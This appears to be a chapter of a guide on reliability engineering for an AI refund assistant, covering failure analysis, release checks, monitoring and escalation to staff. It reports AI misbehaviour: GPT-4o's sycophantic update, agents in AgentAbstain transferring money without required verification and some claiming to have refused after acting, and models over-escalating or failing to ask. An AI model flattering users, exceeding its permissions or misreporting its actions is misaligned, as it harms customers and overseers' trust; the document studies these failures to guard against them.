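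Other industries already give severity extra weight when ranking failures. Quality Digest (2020) describes two manufacturing faults with the same risk priority number (the product of severity, frequency and detection scores), although one can kill a customer and the other causes minor annoyance. Car makers' older rules required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. Their newer method, action priority, gives most weight to severity, then frequency, then detection, and SAE International (2021) included it in a revised FMEA standard. In a hospital, *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis* selected every failure with the top severity score for further work, along with others that had high risk priority numbers.

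An FMEA can also miss common failures. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with 22 incidents staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the types of failure in 13 of the incidents. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The shop would therefore benefit from running an FMEA before launch and then correcting it with what reviewers find in traces.

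### Closing the loop

A failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) deals with failures that have already happened. The US military introduced FRACAS in 1985, and its handbook, *MIL-HDBK-2155* (1995), covers both hardware and associated software. Staff report a failure on a standard form, engineers confirm it and find its cause, and someone makes a fix and checks that it works. The process is a closed loop because the report stays open until that check is done.

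In Pan and colleagues' version of FRACAS for AI, a repair can be retraining the model, revising a policy or tightening a check on the agent's actions. Each failure record includes the versions of the model, documents and tools, so engineers can compare the failure rate before and after a repair. In the self-driving data, for example, Cruise's events per mile fell by about 7% a month, a clear improvement. Waymo's fell by about 2% a month, but its counts fluctuated so much that the drop could have been chance, so Pan and colleagues advise continued monitoring instead of claiming progress. They know of no public field data that would allow the same analysis for agents, so the benefit of FRACAS for products like the refund assistant is plausible but unmeasured.

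NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory requires reliability specialists to review each problem report independently before it is closed, according to its *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval*. They check that the analysis addresses the problem and its effect on other items, that engineers have carried out the fix, and that the item has passed the test it originally failed. At a small company, the reviewer could be a developer who didn't write the fix.

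Under JPL's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports*, a closed report gets a "Red Flag" if the failure could have a significant or major effect and the engineers are unsure that the fix works. Somebody must then write down why the remaining risk is acceptable. This rating suits language models well because adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions usually makes a failure less likely without ruling it out. If such a sentence were the shop's only protection against showing people's addresses, the report would deserve a Red Flag even after a hundred clean test runs.

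### Where to make the fix

| Place | Example for the refund assistant | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Explain what `needs_approval` means | Can change behaviour on unrelated requests |
| Retrieved documents | Delete last year's refund policy | The assistant may still misread the current one |
| Tool | Return the last day for a refund, so the model doesn't have to work it out | Other software may rely on the old format |
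| Permission | Allow access only to the verified customer's orders | Blocks some legitimate requests, such as one from a person who received a gift |
| Hard rule in code | Block refunds that exceed what the customer paid | Works only for rules that code can check exactly |
| Removal of the feature | Send all split payments to staff | Costs staff time and makes customers wait |

The engineer tries the quickest fix for the double payments, which is to tell the assistant never to retry a refund call after a timeout. The double payments stop in all 20 test runs. But in eight of 20 runs of a companion test, where the payment has failed, the assistant now tells the customer that the money is on its way. It has also stopped retrying order lookups that time out, although those retries were harmless and often worked.

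This happens because the model processes all its instructions together on every request. A programmer can make a line of code run only after a refund timeout, but an instruction with the same condition may still affect how the model handles other errors.

The engineer removes the new instruction and changes the tool instead. The harness now attaches an identifier to each refund, based on the order and the returned item. If a call arrives with an identifier the payment provider has already processed, the provider returns the original result and moves no money. Repeating the request has the same effect as making it once, which engineers call idempotency, so the assistant can safely try again after any timeout. As a second protection, the tool blocks any refund that would bring total refunds above what the customer paid.

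The code fix needs its own tests, because a badly chosen identifier could block a legitimate refund. If the identifier were only the order number, a customer who returned one lamp on Monday and another on Friday would get only one refund. The engineer adds unit tests for a repeated call and for two separate items. The engineer also adds three cases to the regression set: one where the payment succeeds but the confirmation is lost, one where the payment fails, and one where the customer returns a second item from the same order.

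Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a problem caused by an instruction in April 2026. To make its coding agent write less, the company limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evals, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the limits four days after releasing them.

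Some fixes are available only to the company that trains the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward for that personality, which tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. It removed the personality, the reward and some of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the habit even without the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI added an instruction against it in its coding agent, Codex. Adding an instruction can be a sensible temporary fix when correcting the training takes months.

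### Checks before and during a release

The shop should set its release threshold before it sees the results, because a narrow miss is tempting to explain away afterward. For example, it could require that no run refunds a stranger or skips the identity check, and that at least 98% of regression runs pass. A new version that meets the threshold can then go through a shadow run, where it processes copies of live requests using a stand-in for the payment system. Customers see only the old version's replies.

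Shadow runs work best for a single decision, such as which order to look up. If the old version asked for the order number but the new one would have asked for a photo, the customer's next message doesn't answer the new version's question. The engineer can avoid this by giving the new version the conversation so far and comparing only its next step. Shadowing a whole week would cost about £210.

Next, the shop can release the version to a small share of customers, which engineers call a canary release. A 5% share would be about 150 requests in a week. Even if all of them went well, the true failure rate could be as high as 2%. Double payments happened once in 2,000 requests, so this canary release would probably not include one. Its main benefit is that a serious fault would reach 150 customers instead of 3,000.

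An A/B test runs long enough to compare the two versions' results. The shop should assign versions by customer rather than by message, or somebody who comes back with a photo might find the assistant behaving differently. It also has to choose a suitable measure. Customer satisfaction alone would be a poor one, because an assistant that refunded everybody would score very well on it.

If something goes wrong, the team needs to roll back to the previous version. To do that, it has to save each version's instructions, tool code, model settings and documents together, since old instructions may not work with a new tool. A rollback can't recover money the assistant has already paid out, so someone has to find and correct the affected accounts.

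Finally, the shop can pin the model, which means requesting a specific version instead of whichever one the supplier currently recommends. This keeps the model from changing unannounced and gives the team time to test a replacement. But the supplier can still withdraw the pinned version or change the software and hardware it runs on.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

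OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, evals on fixed datasets looked fine, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like OpenAI's new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evals required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

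The A/B test was a weak check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to please people would probably get good ratings whether or not its answers had improved.

The missing eval is harder to excuse because OpenAI's published specification for model behaviour already had a section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025). A team can avoid this kind of gap by checking that each of its written rules has at least one test.

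OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy evals to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin", compared its longer follow-up to a good post-mortem of an outage.

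### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

A model can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude lowered the quality of some responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains what happened:

| Bug | Effect | Main dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse responses from Sonnet 4 | Began 5 August; fix released from 4 September |
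| A faulty setting on one type of chip | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Began 25 August; rolled back 2 September |
| A fault in the software that selects the next token | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choices | Began in late August; rolled back 4 and 12 September |

The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests between servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

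A standard eval could miss the early stage. In a run of 500 questions, a bug that affects 0.8% of requests would reach about four. Even if it turned four right answers into wrong ones, the score would fall by less than one percentage point, while the sampling error at a score of around 80% would be nearly two points. An eval run on unaffected servers would miss the bug entirely.

Anthropic says its evals missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Releasing changes to small groups first hadn't caught the three bugs either. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints increased on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

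The token-selection bug is an example of an old failure coming back. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token sometimes went missing at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault. That fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on conditions such as how many requests the chip was processing together, so a regression test that always ran under the same conditions could easily have missed it. Before removing any workaround, a team should test under the range of conditions found in live use.

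Anthropic replaced the faulty token-selection method with a slightly slower, exact one and added a check for unexpected characters. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems customers use. A company that pins its model version can't control such faults, but it can run a few dozen of its own test cases through the live service every day.

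### A similar failure in 2026

The word limit was one of three changes behind a month of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the agent reasoned by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its evals had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but the company misjudged which mattered more to users. It reversed the change on 7 April.

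The other change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got through code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

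As in 2025, several overlapping changes looked like a general decline, and neither evals nor internal use reproduced it at first. Anthropic's earlier promise of better evals hadn't prevented this, but that promise mostly concerned the systems that run the model, which worked normally this time. Anthropic has now promised to run a broad set of evals for every change to Claude Code's instructions, test the effect of each line, and release changes gradually if they might make the agent less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version customers have. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports that OpenAI made a similar change while investigating complaints about Codex, moving all internal use to the same setup as its customers.

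The refund assistant could easily have a bug like the one that affected returning sessions. Customers often go away to take a photo and reply the next day, while most test conversations finish within a minute. The engineer should add a test case with a long gap between two messages.

All these accounts come from the companies responsible, which choose what to publish. They are good evidence of how failures can get past tests, but they can't show how often that happens.

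### Watching the live product

An ordinary outage is easier to notice than a shop's assistant starting to refuse valid refunds. When a faulty configuration update disrupted ChatGPT in July 2026, users saw more errors, and the service recovered about three hours after the disruption began (OpenAI, 2026). Wrongly refused refunds produce no such errors, so the shop needs other signals to detect them.

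One signal is repeat contacts, the share of customers who write again about the same order within seven days. Suppose this is normally 6%, or 180 of a week's 3,000 customers. If customers came back independently of one another, the number would rarely exceed about 219. But a single late delivery van can bring back dozens of customers at once, so real counts vary more. Waymo's monthly counts in Pan and colleagues' data had about twice the variance expected from independent events. With that much variation, the shop should set its alert at about 236. The signal is also delayed, because the shop has to wait a week to see who came back.

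Grading a random sample measures the failure rate more directly, but weekly figures are noisy. If the true failure rate is 4%, a sample of 100 sessions will contain one to eight failures in most weeks. The engineer should look at several weeks together and use the same grader throughout.

The overall rate can also fall because customers ask for different things. Suppose the assistant handles 98% of simple refunds correctly and 80% of split payments. If split payments make up 10% of requests and simple refunds the rest, the overall rate is 96.2%. After Christmas, when many people return things bought partly with gift cards, split payments might make up 30%, and the rate would fall to 92.6% although the assistant hadn't changed. Engineers call a change in the mix of requests "drift", and they can see it by reporting each type separately.

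Running the same test cases every day helps the engineer tell drift from a fault in the product. If the live rate falls but the daily test results stay steady, the requests have probably changed. If both fall, the engineer should suspect the model, a tool or the instructions. New kinds of request may not match any existing type, so someone needs to read a few of the sessions that the software can't classify.

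The response should depend on how serious the problem is. Pan and colleagues describe responses ranging from extra logging, to pausing the agent or asking a person to confirm, to blocking the action or isolating the system. A small rise in repeat contacts might only justify reading more traces, but a refund to a stranger would justify suspending all automatic refunds until the engineer finds the cause.

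The double-payment entry stays open after the fix goes live. If the fix had no effect, about 15% of timeouts would still lead to a double payment, and the chance of 20 in a row without one would be about 4%. The number of timeouts matters more than the number of weeks, because two weeks with only three timeouts would probably pass without a double payment even if the fix had failed. The engineer also has the tool record every repeated call it blocks. After three weeks there have been 24 timeouts, four blocked repeats and no double payments. A second developer closes the entry, and the query for overpaid orders still runs every night.

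## When should a human take over?

The refund assistant can have six kinds of reason to escalate a case to staff:

| Reason | Example | What detects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer asks for a person | "can i speak to someone pls" | The model |
| A rule requires it | The refund is over £100 | Code |
| The action is large or hard to undo | The customer wants the money sent to a different bank account | Code |
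| The assistant is likely to be wrong | The courier and the customer disagree about whether the parcel arrived | A confidence signal |
| It keeps failing | The order lookup has returned nothing three times | A counter in code |
| Somebody may be at risk | The toaster caught fire and burned the customer's hand | The model, with a word list in code as a backup |

Code should detect anything the harness can read from a tool call or a database, such as an amount or a new bank account. The model has to recognise when a customer asks for a person or describes an injury, because customers word these messages in many different ways. Even then, it's safer if the model only raises a flag and code makes the transfer, so that a flagged case reaches staff whatever the model writes next.

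*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that uses signals from the model to propose an escalation and ordinary code to decide whether to make it. The decision depends on running counts of clarifying questions and requests for a person, which reset when the customer changes the subject. The counts prevent one stray word from sending a customer to staff, but a company could also use them to make customers ask three times before they reach anyone.

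For large or irreversible actions, Pan and colleagues want permissions and policy checks that the agent can't waive. They suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like an untrusted account's. Instructions alone aren't enough. In a simulated test in *AgentAbstain*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing, then transferred $500 anyway. Many of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed also limit how many steps an agent runs before a person intervenes.

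### When is a person worth the cost?

When the assistant might be wrong, the shop has to compare two costs. Suppose an error costs *C*, a person's time costs *H*, and people make the same error at rate *h*. If the assistant has a probability *p* of being wrong, the expected cost of letting it act is *p* × *C*. Escalating costs *H* + *h* × *C*, because the shop pays for the person and the person is sometimes wrong too. Escalating is cheaper when

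*p* > *H*/*C* + *h*

For the refund assistant, suppose *H* is £6, about £3 for staff time and £3 for the customer's wait. A wrong decision costs £80 on average, including lost money, repairs to the account and lost goodwill, and staff get 2% of these cases wrong. The threshold is then 6/80 + 0.02, or 9.5%. If a request has a 5% chance of error, letting the assistant act costs £4 on average and escalating costs £7.60. At a 15% chance of error, acting costs £12, so the shop should escalate.

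The threshold falls as the cost of an error, *C*, rises. It is 22% if an error on a cheap kettle costs £30, and 3% if an error costs £600. It never falls below the human error rate, *h*, because passing a case to somebody more likely to get it wrong saves nothing. The formula therefore can't justify every escalation. For example, the shop may want a named person to approve refunds over £100 so that somebody is accountable, even if the assistant makes fewer mistakes.

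### What to do when staff are short

Suppose 60 of the week's 3,000 requests have a 40% chance of error, 120 have a 15% chance, 420 have a 5% chance and the other 2,400 have a 1% chance. The table shows what happens as the shop hands more of them to staff. The costs include those of the staff's own mistakes.

| Requests handed over | Number | Share the assistant handles | Errors among those it handles | Expected weekly cost |
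| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100% | 87 (2.9%) | £6,960 |
| Chance of error 40% | 60 | 98% | 63 (2.1%) | £5,496 |
| 15% or more | 180 | 94% | 45 (1.6%) | £4,968 |
| 5% or more | 600 | 80% | 24 (1.0%) | £6,480 |

Handing over 180 requests costs least, which is consistent with the 9.5% threshold. If half the support team is ill and staff can take only 60 requests, the shop should give them the 60 riskiest, which means raising the threshold above 15%. This has the same effect as raising *H* from £6 to more than £10.40, because each case staff accept now keeps them from taking another. The shortage costs the shop £528 a week, so overtime would be worthwhile if it added less than that to the normal cost of the other 120 escalations.

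According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. The paper models several agents that share one person's attention, and shows that the right choice for one agent depends on how available that person is and what the other agents need. It also gives some support to using a count of failed attempts to decide when to escalate. In its model, once an agent has done everything else it can, the number of failed searches determines whether it should search again or ask a person.

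A staff shortage should raise the threshold for escalation only in doubtful cases. A customer with a burned hand still needs a person, and a £140 refund still needs human approval.

### Where the rule comes from

*Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites C. K. Chow's papers on character-recognition systems (1957) and on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases (1970). As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents Chow's rule, a system answers only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − λ, where λ is the cost of rejecting a case divided by the cost of an error. For the shop, λ would be 6/80, and Chow's rule is the same as the cost rule if staff make no errors.

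Research on selective prediction, in which a system answers only some cases, extended this idea. Researchers plot the error rate among answered cases against coverage, the share of cases answered. The shop's table gives four points on this curve. The first 60 handovers remove 24 errors from the assistant's work, or one for every 2.5 cases, while the last 420 remove 21, or one for every 20. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of Chow's error-reject curve at any point equals the rejection threshold, which is why the returns diminish. A team that can't put a price on an error can still use the curve to choose a threshold, for example by finding the highest coverage that keeps the error rate below 2%.

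Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, also takes account of how well the person would do. That adds *h* to the formula and lets it vary from case to case. If a photo is too blurred to show any damage, for example, both the assistant and a member of staff may well be wrong, so it would be better to ask the customer for another one. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about agents in general. Two sessions can have the same chance of failure even if a quick question would rescue one of them and the other can't be rescued at all.

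### Calibration and discrimination

All these calculations need an estimate of *p*, which the assistant doesn't provide. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that Chow's rule assumes the confidence scores are the true probabilities. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 9.5%, confusing a 20% risk with a 40% risk does no harm unless staff are short and the shop has to choose the riskiest cases.

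A confidence signal can be good in two ways, calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated signal matches the actual success rate, so about 90% of requests with 90% confidence succeed. A signal that discriminates well ranks successes above failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by grouping tasks with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and averaging the gaps. They measure discrimination with AUROC, the fraction of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence. AUROC is 1 for perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random guesses.

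Suppose the assistant reports 97.1% confidence on every request, and 97.1% of requests succeed. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which requests to escalate. The estimated risk is always 2.9%, so the assistant never escalates anything, including the 60 requests with a 40% chance of error.

Suppose the agent reports 70% confidence whenever it is going to succeed and 60% whenever it is going to fail. Its calibration is terrible, and with a 9.5% threshold for the risk of failure, it would escalate every request. But its confidence perfectly separates successes from failures, so an engineer could fix the calibration by replacing each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that level. Such recalibration can't fix poor discrimination. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated one agent's stated confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but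 its AUROC, which measures discrimination, barely changed, from 0.591 to 0.588.

In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models and was particularly strong in Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline customer-service tasks, but on the open-ended research tasks it had not improved noticeably and had got worse in some of the newest models. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the online summary of the results, has the heading "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates", which slightly understates the improvement on the airline tasks.

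Those results are only a rough guide for the shop. The researchers asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished, but the refund assistant would have to give its confidence before it moved any money.

### Which signal to use

The easiest signal to collect is stated confidence, which the engineer gets by asking the model how likely it is to be right. Several recent studies found it to be a poor signal. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five model architectures on six levels of task. Small changes to the prompt altered the stated confidence, which was almost unrelated to how often repeated answers agreed or to signals inside the model (a correlation of 0.086).

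Lin and colleagues asked an agent at each step how likely it was to answer a research question correctly. Its estimates ranked runs only slightly better than a baseline that used just the number of steps taken so far (an AUROC of 0.591 against 0.562). At the first step it underestimated its chances by 17 percentage points on average, and at the sixth it overestimated them by 32. Few runs lasted six steps, and the model dates from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current agents. They still show that averaging over a whole run can hide large errors in opposite directions.

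A second signal is agreement between repeated runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required searching several documents. For three of the models on 100 of the questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence. Combining the two did no better than agreement alone.

Mehta also tried answering only when three runs agreed:

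| Model | Accuracy of a single run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Share of questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 87% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 88% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 88% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 73% | 65% |

Agreement between runs can't catch an error that the agent makes every time. Such errors made up 61% of Claude's mistakes but 25% of Llama's, although strict marking accounts for some of the apparent errors. The assistant's gift-card bug appeared in nine runs out of ten, so three runs would all have shown it about 73% of the time. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) warns that agreement stops being informative as agents become nearly deterministic, because they then repeat their mistakes too.

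The shop would also have to stop the extra runs from issuing refunds. It could run the assistant three times with a stand-in tool that only records the proposed refund, then make the real payment if all three proposals match. The extra runs would add up to 14p per request, or as much as £420 a week on top of a £210 model bill, so the shop might use this check only for refunds above £50.

The third option is to have a separate checker examine the proposed refund before it goes through. The checker can be code, a second language model, or a small statistical model trained on the shop's own traces. Lin and colleagues describe Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a trained checker that uses features of a whole run. Its developers tested it on eight benchmarks. *Proxy Confidence* observes that most checkers based on a second language model rely on what that model writes, and proposes using its token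 probabilities instead. A checker can catch errors the assistant makes consistently, but it consistently misses some errors itself, as AI judges do. The shop should therefore compare all three signals on the same few hundred sessions its expert already marked.

### Missed and needless escalations

Whichever signal the shop chooses, it can count two kinds of mistake. Suppose the assistant would fail in 50 of 1,000 sessions if nobody intervened. A signal catches 80% of those failures and wrongly flags 10% of the other sessions:

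| | Would have failed | Would have succeeded | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sent to staff | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Left to the assistant | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Staff receive 135 cases, of which only 40 need them, and the signal misses ten failures. At the shop's costs, the escalations and missed failures cost £1,826 in total, compared with £4,000 if the assistant handled everything. Staff might still reasonably complain that 70% of the escalations are needless.

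If the assistant improves until only ten sessions in 1,000 would fail, the same signal sends 107 to staff, of which eight need it. The total cost is about £973, compared with £800 for no escalation, because a flagged session has only a 7.5% chance of failing, which is below the 9.5% threshold. An unchanged signal that was once worth having may therefore waste money as the assistant improves.

Needless escalations are fairly easy to estimate, because staff can mark the cases the assistant should have finished. The engineer and a support colleague did this and judged that the assistant could have handled eight of 30 cases. To find missed escalations, someone has to read a random sample of the sessions the assistant closed. Lin and colleagues recommend switching the escalation policy off when testing a signal, since otherwise the policy determines which sessions run to the end. The engineer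 can do this safely on the evaluation dataset because the refunds there aren't real.

An escalation test has to check whether the case needed a person and whether the assistant passed it to one. *SCOPE* (2026) checks these separately and passes a session only if the two results match. The first check covers the whole conversation, and the second covers only the assistant's final reply. Opening a ticket for a specialist counts as an escalation, but giving the customer a phone number or a link to the general help page doesn't.

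### Do current agents escalate when they should?

Recent tests suggest that they often don't. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or confused three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague for them, but got an answer only if its question targeted one of the gaps. These are the results for the database tasks, where success means at least one correct result in three attempts:

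| Model | Success with all the facts | Success when it has to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The drop in success looks worse than the underlying problem because an agent has to resolve every gap to succeed. An agent that asks about each of four gaps with probability 61% would ask about all four only about 14% of the time. The share of gaps an agent asks about and the share of its questions that are useful are therefore better for comparing agents. By these measures, GPT-5.3-Codex mostly failed to ask, while Gemini asked about more gaps but wasted most of its questions. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and its success rate improved,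 including on the kind of task it hadn't trained on.

*AgentAbstain* tests whether agents act when they should and hold back when they should. It contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases that called for action, but held back in only 59.1% of those that didn't. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

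The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that altered records or sent messages and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. That difference mostly disappeared once Liu and colleagues accounted for how well the models did the underlying tasks. In 2.6% of the cases where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed to have refused. For GPT-5.1, this happened in about one in ten such cases among tasks that changed something. A grader that checked only the final message would have passed those sessions. Each model attempted each task only once, and later models may do better.

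Changing the model can also change how often the assistant escalates. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple prediction would be. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. That threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano, and over 100% for two others, so those two tended to escalate even when the prediction was almost certain to be right. When the models weren't told the accuracy, they overestimated their own in 66% of the conditions tested. If a shop switched from one of these models to another, its support queue could become several times as long, even with the same requests.

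Stating the costs in the prompt helped some models. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice 65% of the time without that information, 76% with it, and 87% when it also reasoned for longer. For Qwen3.5-9B, stating the costs made little difference without extended reasoning. A version of Qwen trained to work through the calculation made the lower-cost choice almost every time, but its rate fell to about 84% when it no longer received the accuracy figure. This suggests that the arithmetic is easier than estimating the risk, so the shop can do the arithmetic in code and concentrate on getting a good estimate.

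### Escalating early enough

An accurate warning is no use once the refund has been paid. Pan and colleagues list late escalation as a failure in its own right, and Lin and colleagues note that passing a case on is most valuable before an irreversible step. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the timing as a choice at each step between carrying on and handing over. In that study the case goes to a stronger model instead of a person, and under simplifying assumptions the best threshold for handing over changes during the run. The refund assistant can wait with little risk while it is only looking things up, and the next lookup may settle the doubt. The most important check comes just before the refund call.

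Customers' patience also limits how long the assistant can wait. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. Support workers supervised an AI agent and could take over its chats, and monitoring software also told them when to step in. The table covers 11,069 of the agent's chats and compares them with similar chats that people handled from the start:

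| Why a person took over | Share of chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software found a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
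| Nobody took over | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The frustration alerts tended to come late in the chat, while workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so much earlier. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention prevents some of the damage. That is plausible, but the experiment randomly assigned which workers used the agent, not when they took over. Customers who became frustrated may have had harder problems or less patience to begin with, and matching them with similar chats can't fully correct for that. Ratings also fell when nobody took over, even though those customers were no more likely to come back, so some customers may prefer talking to a person.

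The refund assistant's most common failure is asking for something the customer has already given. The harness can count repeated requests for an order number or a photo. If the assistant escalates at the second such request, rather than waiting for signs of anger, a person can take over while the customer is only mildly annoyed.

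## How should the handover to a human be designed?

Taking over early helps only if the person knows what has already happened and what they are supposed to do. In a transfer, a member of staff takes the whole case and the assistant stops. In an approval, the assistant keeps the case but needs permission for one action, such as a £140 refund. In a review afterwards, the assistant has already acted and a person checks the result. The shop might use rules like these, with invented deadlines:

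| | Transfer of a case | Approval of one action | Review afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | The courier and the customer disagree about a delivery | A £140 refund | 30 of last week's refunds |
| What the person sees | The request, the confirmed facts, the customer's own account and anything the assistant promised | The exact order, amount and card, the rule that applies, and earlier refunds on the order | The whole trace and the refund record |
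| How long they have | Two minutes in live chat, otherwise until the end of the day | Four working hours | One week |
| What they may change | Anything the policy lets staff change | The order or amount; they can also reject the refund or take over the case | The customer's account and the session's label, but the money has gone |
| If nobody answers | The customer gets a time for a reply, and a supervisor gets an alert | No refund; the request goes to a second approver | The shop lowers the limit for automatic refunds until reviews catch up |

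The shop should never treat silence as approval. An approval should cover only the exact action the person saw. If the customer adds a £20 coffee grinder to the request while waiting, the approval for £140 doesn't cover £160. Just before paying, the harness should check that the payment matches the approved one and that nobody has already refunded the order.

For transfers, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring both the time until somebody acknowledges the case and the time until they have competent control of it. If a support worker clicks "accept" after 20 seconds and then spends four minutes working out what happened, they score well on the first measure, but the customer has waited more than four minutes.

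### A good handover note and a poor one

Suppose a customer reports that a £140 coffee machine never arrived, but the courier's record shows a delivery. The assistant could pass the case on with this note:

> Customer is unhappy about a missing coffee machine. I've checked the order and everything looks fine. Please refund as soon as possible. I told her it's being sorted.

A better note would be:

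> The decision is whether to refund the customer, replace the item or open a claim with the courier. Order 8127 is a £140 coffee machine, paid for by bank card. The customer's identity is confirmed, and they have had no earlier refunds. The courier recorded leaving the order with the neighbour at number 14 on 12 June at 14:10. The customer says nothing arrived and number 14 has been empty since May. I haven't checked the courier's delivery photo because the lookup failed twice. I told the customer that a colleague will reply by 5 pm today, but I didn't promise a refund.

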